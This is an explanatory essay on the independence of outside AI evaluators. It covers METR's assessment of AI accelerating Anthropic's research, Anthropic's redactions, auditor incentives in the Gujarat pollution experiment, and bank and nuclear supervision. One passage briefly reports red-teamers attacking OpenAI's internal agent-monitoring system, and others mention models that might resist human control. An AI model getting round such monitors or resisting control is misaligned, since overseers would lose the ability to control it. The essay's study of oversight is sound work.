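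METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, but Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. AI was mostly helping people do research and was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

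In informal Slack polls, employees estimated an average speedup of about 12 times in their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how both this figure and a doubling could be true, although they look wildly inconsistent. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

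Cotra treats progress in capabilities as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, the labour needed grows with the square of the speedup if labour alone increases, so finding better algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra arrives at perhaps 10 times as much labour.

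This calculation shows that the polls and the benchmark estimate are compatible, but the model is too simple to confirm either. Outsiders have to rely on such reconstructions because Anthropic removed METR's more direct evidence.

### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, detailed estimates of AI's contribution to model development, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore examine much of the argument that progress has accelerated, but much less of the argument that AI is the main cause or that the acceleration will continue.

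Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain how to combine it. This makes the redactions a more serious problem, because when evidence is ambiguous, the conclusion depends more on who is judging. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Redactions don't always weaken a report this much. In the report on its spring pilot with four companies, METR noted wherever missing information was important to a conclusion, and stated that there were no other such gaps.

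### The Risk Report that Anthropic published in August

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's Risk Reports explain why the company considers the danger from its current models acceptable. METR could compare the public August edition with a private version, which it received along with the other non-public data from its assessment.

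The two versions differed on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In public, the company described a significant speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, the company's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

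The public sentence was arguably accurate about the central estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of more capable models. According to Cotra, the version in force since July sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration that is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating that research.

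METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had written in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra went further, concluding from METR's report that the company had already crossed it.

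METR did not accuse Anthropic of a false statement, and the data could support either conclusion. Still, only someone who had read both versions could have told the public that the official wording left out a serious possibility. METR published this even though Anthropic had a right to redact, which is better evidence of METR's editorial independence than the headline estimate is. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, pointed out that the company was speeding up while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. That was awkward for Anthropic, but Amodei had already cited the acceleration as a reason for his proposal, and investors could read it as good news.

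### The dispute over the redactions

Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR recorded this reason without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish conceded the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details have commercial value and could help rivals speed up.

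This is partly a safety argument. If the danger comes from labs improving their models too quickly, publishing methods for doing so would make it worse. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the same redactions, and an outsider who cannot see the passages cannot tell which reason mattered more. The safety argument is stronger for a description of a new training method, which would help a rival directly, than for an estimate of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, which would be less useful but might still help a rival decide where to invest.

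The company has applied the same reasoning to the UK Parliament. On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report, including the basis for its redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White broadly accepted METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions make it hard for others to verify the work, calling this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

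White did not explain why a committee of legislators, which is not a competing lab, could not read the material in confidence. The refusal leaves METR as the only outside body known to have seen the evidence for METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. He suggested that the US Congress should want to see the full version, and backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would compel the company to hand over documents, which neither METR's agreement nor Byrne's letter could do.

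Critics have two further answers to Anthropic. Brinsa argues that if each model helps to build the next one, oversight has to happen between an advance inside the lab and its public disclosure. Withholding evidence for a few months might be harmless in a slow field, but an AI lab could move on to another generation of models in that time.

The other answer is that the field lacks settled standards. In September, before METR's report appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people were talking about verifying and auditing AI safety before the science could support it. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An auditor's verdict is therefore largely expert judgement. Cotra objects that a field cannot develop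 safety standards from such judgements if nobody else can examine the grounds for them. An accountant can keep a client's books private because other accountants know what rules the audit followed. METR had no such rules to follow, so the public loses more when METR withholds its evidence.

### What a verdict is worth without its evidence

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the auditor. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk from a company's models is high, and an auditor then reports that the risk is low. This auditor reports low risk in 90% of cases where the risk is low and in 30% of cases where it is high.

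Out of 1,000 such companies, 200 would have high risk and 800 low risk. The auditor would say "low" about 720 of the low-risk companies and 60 of the high-risk ones. Of these 780 reassuring verdicts, 60 would be wrong, so the verdict cuts the reader's estimate from 20% to about 8%. The general formula is:

chance of high risk after a "low" verdict = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × l)

Here p is the reader's starting estimate, h is how often the auditor says "low" when the risk is high, and l is how often the auditor says "low" when the risk is low.

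A more lenient auditor, perhaps one that wants to keep its access, might say "low" in 60% of high-risk cases. Then 120 of its 840 "low" verdicts would be wrong, and a "low" verdict would reduce the reader's estimate of the chance of high risk only to about 14%. A reader who thinks the two kinds of auditor are equally likely would end up at about 11%.

Both auditors would report "low" in the same way, and their records on low-risk companies would be identical, because both are right about those 90% of the time. They differ only when the risk is high, and by then it may be too late to learn which kind of auditor made the assessment. If the auditor publishes its evidence, other experts can check whether it supports the verdict. Otherwise, readers have to judge the auditor by its incentives and past behaviour.

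METR disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is a reason to worry that it may be too lenient. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

METR's earlier conduct is more encouraging. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions. It also found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which became the subject of METR's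 autumn assessment.

METR wrote that, based on the report's evidence alone, it would likely have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published a second review alongside the original to cover them. For these reviews, METR also saw an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it had also seen five passages that Anthropic had redacted from an earlier public report.

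An auditor that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published the miscounted survey answer. But METR agreed with the company in both May and November that catastrophic risk was low, so readers have not yet seen what METR would publish, or what Anthropic would remove, if they disagreed about the level of risk.

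## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An AI lab chooses its own outside evaluators and can dismiss them. That gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient even if, like METR, it takes no money from the lab. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment on such incentives among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. False reports of compliance fell by about 80% when factories could no longer choose or pay their auditors and other experts re-checked the auditors' readings.

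### Why an auditor might go easy on a client

In most audit markets, the company under audit picks the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market that worked differently. The public wants an accurate report, but the company usually wants a favourable one. Auditors can see which reports bring clients back, so the company doesn't have to offer a bribe.

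Four kinds of ties can bias an auditor toward the company. The most obvious is money, which includes donations and free products as well as fees. Even a company that pays nothing may be able to end the engagement by dismissing the auditor or cutting off its access. The auditor may also hope for future work, either another contract or a job for one of its staff. Finally, auditors may have social ties to the people they check, as friends, former colleagues or office neighbours.

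Money, dismissal and future work all matter because the auditor has something to lose. An auditor that cares only about its income will soften a report when

r × V > q × D

Here r is how much an honest but unfavourable report raises the chance of losing the client, and V is the client's value to the auditor. If the auditor softens the report instead, q is the chance that someone discovers it, and D is the auditor's loss if they do.

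Suppose a client is worth $100,000 to an auditor, and an honest report would raise the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points. Honesty then costs the auditor $50,000 on average. If getting caught softening the report would cost $1 million but happens only 1% of the time, softening costs $10,000 on average, so it is more profitable than honesty. If the chance of getting caught rises to 20%, softening costs $200,000 on average, and honesty becomes more profitable.

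Social closeness can bias an auditor without any such calculation. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein suggesting that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with a high potential to pollute. Each plant in the study's category hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. As formal safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the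 loss of its water and electricity.

The system still worked badly. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

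Working with the regulator, the researchers studied all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 of these, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
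4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the ordinary system, without warning their auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

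| | Ordinary system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for airborne particles, while the re-checks found 59% above it. The new rules greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it, since auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the re-checks found. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms taking the new work.

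About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings.

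The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those against plants slightly above it. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly at plants that had reason to fear the regulator's response. An AI lab's evaluators could become much more independent without there being a regulator that would punish serious violations they reported.

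### How far the result carries

Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checks. Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, which gives some weaker evidence of its separate effect. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary system. The researchers had not randomised this change, so linking the rise to the new pay means assuming that nothing else changed at the same time. They also found tentative signs that auditors under the ordinary system became more accurate after a recent re-check.

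The parts probably depended on one another. An auditor whom nobody re-checks can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help an auditor win work despite the re-checks. An assigned auditor who is paid too little cannot afford to measure properly. The results therefore don't show that changing who pays would by itself have cut false reports by 80%.

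The result is even harder to apply to AI, because the re-checks relied on agreed measurements. Two testers can measure the same chimney and compare numbers. Some questions about an AI lab are similar, such as what share of its agents' activity the monitoring software covered last month, or whether training rewarded a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. But there is no settled measure of whether a model might resist human control. Two honest evaluators could reach different answers, and a bonus for matching the re-check would reward the auditor for agreeing with the second evaluator rather than for being right.

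Gujarat also had plenty of auditors, with 42 firms taking part in the first year. AI has a handful of organisations with different specialities, so random assignment could send experts on deceptive models to study a lab's biosecurity safeguards. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as is true of AI labs. They add that a market with few auditors can encourage better work because each has more of a reputation to protect. But they say recent American experience shows that this isn't enough without oversight.

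The Gujarat auditors spent about three days a year at each plant. Embedded evaluators spend months among the people they assess, so the experiment gives little reason to think that better financial incentives would also counter the effects of social closeness.

### How AI evaluators are funded

METR has the strictest rule about money. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from frontier lab employees or at their direction. It relies on foundations, individual donors and pooled funds, with a small contract from the European AI Office. It does use "significant free tokens", the units in which AI companies sell access to their models. These can be worth a lot, since running AI agents for the Hugging Face investigation cost roughly $400,000.

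Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows money from AI developers and their employees, provided that Transluce discloses the proportions. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves and, as of November 2026, had carried out no paid evaluations. OpenAI cannot cancel its employees' gifts. But Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, and because so much of its 2025 revenue came from employees of OpenAI's main rival, outsiders might distrust its criticism of OpenAI as much as its praise.

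Apollo Research generally asks for market-rate payment, reasoning that evaluators in an established industry get paid for their work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out both payment that depends on the findings and other grants or investments from organisations Apollo evaluates. It also bars staff from evaluating a company in which they have a financial interest. These rules are sensible, but they don't deal with future work, since an evaluator paid a fixed fee for one evaluation can still hope to be hired for the next.

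Accenture has a different problem, because its planned investment in evaluation capacity alongside Anthropic gives it a large commercial interest in staying on good terms with Anthropic. Six days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, over 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), under which a frontier lab should not own or govern its evaluators, pay them according to their findings, or have other significant commercial business with them. One could argue that Accenture's investment is evaluation work rather than "other" business, but Accenture would have the same commercial interest either way.

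Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four partners, received an investment from OpenAI's rival Anthropic in April 2025, as Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The forum's AEF-1 standard requires an evaluator to disclose such a stake, but it bars financial control only by the company under evaluation. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Such a stake would give Goodfire little reason to flatter OpenAI, though OpenAI might hesitate to show Goodfire everything.

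### The case against METR's independence

Gyges made the most forceful case against METR in a September 2026 essay, starting with social ties. In a disclosure that Gyges quotes, METR acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest, and that METR would probably have to withdraw if accountants' rules applied to it. Gyges challenged METR to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

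Gyges also doubted METR's financial independence. Free tokens are worth cash, even if METR would never resell them. The argument about donations concerns Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI nonprofits whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation from which METR split off. METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspected that everyone expected this money to reach METR, but conceded that there was no proof.

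The funding chain is the weaker part of this case. METR has many other donors, and a donor several steps away from Anthropic would find it hard to punish METR for a particular finding. The difference in size is a more serious objection. METR tells the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges mentioned last, as the least of the objections, that Anthropic can remove METR if it doesn't "play nice". This objection is probably the hardest to answer, because it would apply even to an evaluator with no financial ties to the company and no friends there.

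Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extended the criticism to the whole field. Bak-Coleman found that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations share donors and staff with AI companies and with effective altruist charities. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and it has funded much of AI safety research. In Bak-Coleman's account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. Bak-Coleman asked how people would react if BP and Shell took the AI companies' place. The argument concerns public trust more than any individual's honesty, so proving that a particular evaluator behaved well would not fully answer it.

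Auditors embedded in a lab find it harder to avoid becoming close to its staff. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff, and end up criticising people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Such capture can happen even if the lab doesn't pay the auditor. But evaluators also need to talk to staff to do their work well.

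These ties became a political problem within days of Amodei's essay. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the top AI companies. Critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism and to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

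Ties like these could make evaluators too quick to find danger, because they belong to a movement that has long warned about AI disasters, or too slow to find it, because they have friends at Anthropic. Commercial firms such as Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that also evaluates AI systems, would face fewer complaints about ideology but might have business interests in the companies they assess.

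### What Anthropic and METR say in reply

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets most of this standard, since it takes no money from Anthropic. Its operational independence is more doubtful, because its embedded staff rely on equipment and access that Anthropic could take away. Anthropic also decides which evaluators meet its criteria.

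METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, sets a more demanding test. Staff should imagine publishing every detail of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust" in the assessment. METR commits to mitigating conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest. In November it disclosed its team member's job talks at Anthropic. The AEF-1 checklist, the standard in METR's field, did not require this disclosure, since it covers only staff who work for the company or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation. However, METR itself still applied the outsider test.

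METR has also described its role more modestly than Amodei did. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces an earlier statement in which METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and that it had not meant to claim to provide meaningful oversight. Gyges complains that METR failed to correct the record when Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors.

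The best reply is METR's published criticism, including its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR published this on 22 October, and OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors less than four weeks later.

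In the formula, r seems low for criticism of this kind, since neither company ended its relationship with METR over it. But a company can fix a weakness in its monitoring and take credit for inviting the testers. No evaluator has yet published a finding that would force a lab to delay an important model.

### Ways to make evaluators less dependent

Several remedies could weaken these ties, but each works on only some of them.

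| Remedy | Money | Power to end the engagement | Future work | Social closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on all labs | Strong effect | None | Some | None |
| Assignment by a third party | Little | Strong, if only the third party can dismiss | Strong for contracts | None |
| Rotation | None | None | Some | Strong |
| Cooling-off periods | None | None | Strong for jobs | Some |
| Several auditors at once | None | Some | Little | Little |

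With a levy, every lab would pay a fixed contribution into a fund that someone else controls, and the fund would pay the evaluators. METR would gain less than Apollo Research, which charges for its work, but a fund could buy the tokens that METR now gets free. It could also meet the forum's demand that evaluators stay funded after unflattering findings. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show how well a levy would work, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. If the fund were voluntary, a lab could stop paying after a finding it disliked.

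Having a third party assign the evaluator would address the cause of the problem, since a lab could no longer shop for an easy one. Because there are so few specialists, the third party would have to choose by expertise rather than at random. The AI Evaluator Forum could hardly do this, because its members would be competing for the work. A public agency could, perhaps as part of a system for licensing auditors, but it would need the power to make the lab admit the evaluator it chose.

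Rotation limits the time auditors have to befriend the people they audit, and regulators already use it for resident inspectors at banks and nuclear plants. It should not be relied on alone, because the ordinary system in Gujarat had a three-year limit and still produced false reports. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of company auditors when Congress reformed the profession in 2002, but it did not become law. Replacing the whole team at an AI lab would lose months of knowledge about internal systems. Replacing individuals while keeping the same organisation would lose less, though METR's six people at Anthropic are already about a sixth of its reported staff.

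A cooling-off period would stop people from evaluating a company they had recently left, or from joining one they had recently evaluated. AEF-1 has no cooling-off period. Bak-Coleman notes that scientific journals at least require disclosure of past ties, and that *PNAS* goes back 48 months. He gives the example of a METR researcher who came from OpenAI and later worked on the spring *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, without the connection appearing in the report's checklist. A four-year ban would deprive a small field of expertise, because former lab employees often understand the systems best. It would be more practical to bar them from assessing their former employer, let them assess other labs, and disclose the connection.

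Using several evaluators makes leniency easier to detect only if their work overlaps. OpenAI's four partners mostly study different things, so none routinely checks another's answer as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. A lab could give two teams the same training records and ask each to verify one narrow claim independently. The forum also wants evaluators to be free to disagree with each other publicly. Using several evaluators works best if they don't share donors and former employers. A foundation-funded nonprofit, a consulting firm and a university laboratory might each be biased, but a lab would find it harder to get the same lenient answer from all three.

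## Resident examiners in banks and resident inspectors in nuclear plants

Anthropic likens its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large American banks. Those examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agencies can order the bank to change. Inspectors at American nuclear plants have similar backing. Research on banks suggests that this kind of oversight makes firms take fewer risks. But access and legal power are not enough by themselves. Supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank more than a year before it collapsed in 2023 and did not get them fixed.

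### From an examiner's concern to an order

Several agencies supervise American banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the parent companies of banks and some state-chartered banks, including Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). It consists of a Board in Washington, which sets policy, and twelve regional Reserve Banks, which do most of the examining.

Federal law gives examiners their access. For example, an examiner of a national bank may look into all of the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. A bank therefore cannot drop a subject halfway through an examination, as Anthropic did when METR planned to check how the company divided its computing power.

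At large banks, supervisors combine formal examinations with continuous monitoring. They meet managers regularly, read internal risk reports, and run the same examination at several banks to compare them. SVB had a dedicated team of 15 full-time supervisors in December 2022, more than twice as many people as METR has at Anthropic.

The *Executive Summary* and the supervision chapter of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review show how the concern that SVB managed its risks badly moved through this system.

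1. **Observation.** After the 2020 examination, supervisors told SVB that it needed effective, independent checks on risk, but they still rated its management satisfactory.
2. **Formal finding.** A "matter requiring attention" tells a bank to fix a problem, and a "matter requiring immediate attention" tells it to do so urgently. In May 2022 supervisors issued three urgent findings about SVB's board, risk-management programme and internal audit.
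3. **Rating.** In August 2022 they rated the parent company's governance and controls "Deficient-1", which is less than satisfactory.
4. **Informal enforcement.** Such a rating creates a presumption that supervisors will act, for example through a memorandum of understanding in which the bank agrees to make specific repairs. They worked on SVB's for more than seven months, and the bank failed before they delivered it.
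5. **Formal order.** If a bank still does not comply, the agency can issue a binding order, fine the bank and go to court.
6. **Restrictions.** A parent company that loses its "well managed" status generally needs permission to buy other companies or enter new lines of business. An order can go much further. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance, and it lifted the limit only in June 2025.

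The limit on Wells Fargo's growth is probably the closest thing in banking to making an AI lab slow down. The bank kept operating, but it could not expand until the regulator was satisfied with its controls.

Most of this process is secret. Examination reports, findings and ratings are confidential, and a bank may not reveal its own rating. The agencies generally publish formal orders but not memoranda of understanding. The main reason is that news of a bad rating could start a run on the bank. SVB's depositors therefore could not know what its supervisors had found. After the bank failed, the Federal Reserve released what the law firm Shearman called "a trove of confidential supervisory information" with its review.

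The agency that supervises national banks replaces the lead examiner at each large bank after five years to keep examiners from growing too close to the bank. A senior examiner who leaves government must also usually wait a year before working for a bank he or she recently examined.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s. It normally assigns at least two to each site. They watch the control room, check equipment around the plant, and read workers' reports of problems.

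The NRC's regulations require the plant's owner to give these inspectors free office space and immediate access on the same terms as regular employees. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Altman promised similar employee-like access, but a plant's owner cannot narrow the access its inspectors get. The rule against warnings contrasts with the limits on Apollo Research's conversations with OpenAI's staff.

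Inspectors' findings are colour-coded by how much each problem increased the risk of core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and breaks down.

| Grade | Added risk of core damage, per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

In simplified form, the calculation is:

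added risk = r × t

Here r is the extra yearly risk while the fault is present, and t is the fraction of the year it lasts. Suppose a broken pump adds a risk of 2 in 100,000 per year and goes unrepaired for three months. The added risk is 2 in 100,000 × 0.25, or 5 in 1,000,000, so the finding is white. For subjects that don't fit this calculation, such as emergency planning, the NRC uses other criteria.

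The grades have consequences that plant owners know in advance. Owners correct green problems themselves. More serious or repeated findings bring extra inspections and meetings with senior NRC officials, and in the most serious cases the NRC does not let the plant run. A plant's licence also requires the owner to shut down the reactor if certain safety equipment stays out of service for too long. AI labs have published their own thresholds, but METR's dispute with Anthropic over "less than two" shows how much discretion a company has when it judges for itself whether it has crossed one.

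A resident inspector cannot personally shut down a plant, but the NRC can do so with an order that takes effect immediately. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty.

The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports, apart from those on security. Industry fees fund nearly all of the agency's budget, but a plant's owner cannot choose its inspectors or stop paying because it dislikes a finding. An inspector may stay at one site for at most seven years. The limit was five years until the late 1990s.

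### Evidence that supervision reduces risk

An office move in the 1980s let researchers study what happens when most supervisors leave. The office that supervised savings institutions in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff resigned. The trade magazine Bank Director reports that 37 of 48 employees left. Only two field agents remained for almost 500 institutions. In 1986 the national regulator brought in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks.

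*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that institutions responded to a lack of oversight by making riskier loans, growing faster and relying more on low-quality capital. They became more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because insolvent institutions took longer to close.

In a 2017 version, Kandrac and Schlusche compared the affected institutions with others in districts that had the same regulations but had kept their supervisors. The regulations alone did not hold risk down. The additional risk-taking stopped after the outside examiners arrived. In a 2018 draft, Kandrac and Schlusche found none of these changes at similar institutions under a different supervisor, which is evidence against a regional slump as the cause.

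This is strong evidence that supervision matters. But the institutions simultaneously lost the people who examined them and those who could discipline them, so the study cannot show whether examiners without any power would have had the same effect.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, in *The impact of supervision on bank performance*, studied a smaller difference, between banks that received more attention and those that received less. Suppose two similar banks each have $30 billion in assets, but one is the largest in its district and the other shares its district with several much larger banks. Supervisors' time records show that a bank like the first tends to get more attention, even after allowing for differences in size, complexity and risk.

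Hirtle and colleagues matched banks that got more attention from supervisors with similar banks elsewhere. The more closely supervised banks had safer loans, were less volatile and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. In a summary for the New York Fed, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) added that shareholders of these banks had lower returns, in proportion to the lower risk.

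The extra attention was not assigned at random, and being the biggest bank in a district may matter in ways that the matching missed. The three economists also worked for an institution that supervises banks. Still, their result supports the idea that the time spent on a firm matters, not just whether a regulator exists. But all the banks had supervisors with full legal powers, so this study can't show what attention achieves without those powers either.

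### Silicon Valley Bank

SVB served mainly technology and life-sciences companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Because 94% of its deposits were not federally insured, customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March, before an expected further $100 billion could be withdrawn.

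SVB then had 31 open findings on safety and soundness, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve published the full list, in which fifteen findings concerned information technology, data or outside vendors. Only seven dealt directly with liquidity (the bank's ability to meet withdrawals) or interest-rate risk, the problems that caused the bank to fail. Six of those seven dated from November 2021.

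Supervisors partly failed to see the danger. They did not treat interest-rate risk as material until late 2022, although SVB had breached its own long-term limits on and off since 2017. One common measure made its deposits look stable because it did not reflect that most were large and uninsured.

The supervisors' greater failure was not escalating the problems they did see. In 2020 and 2021 they noted weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk, but raised them only as advice. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests, and its managers switched to less conservative assumptions. The shortfall violated a regulation and should have led to an urgent finding, but supervisors accepted that it was "operational" and kept the liquidity rating satisfactory.

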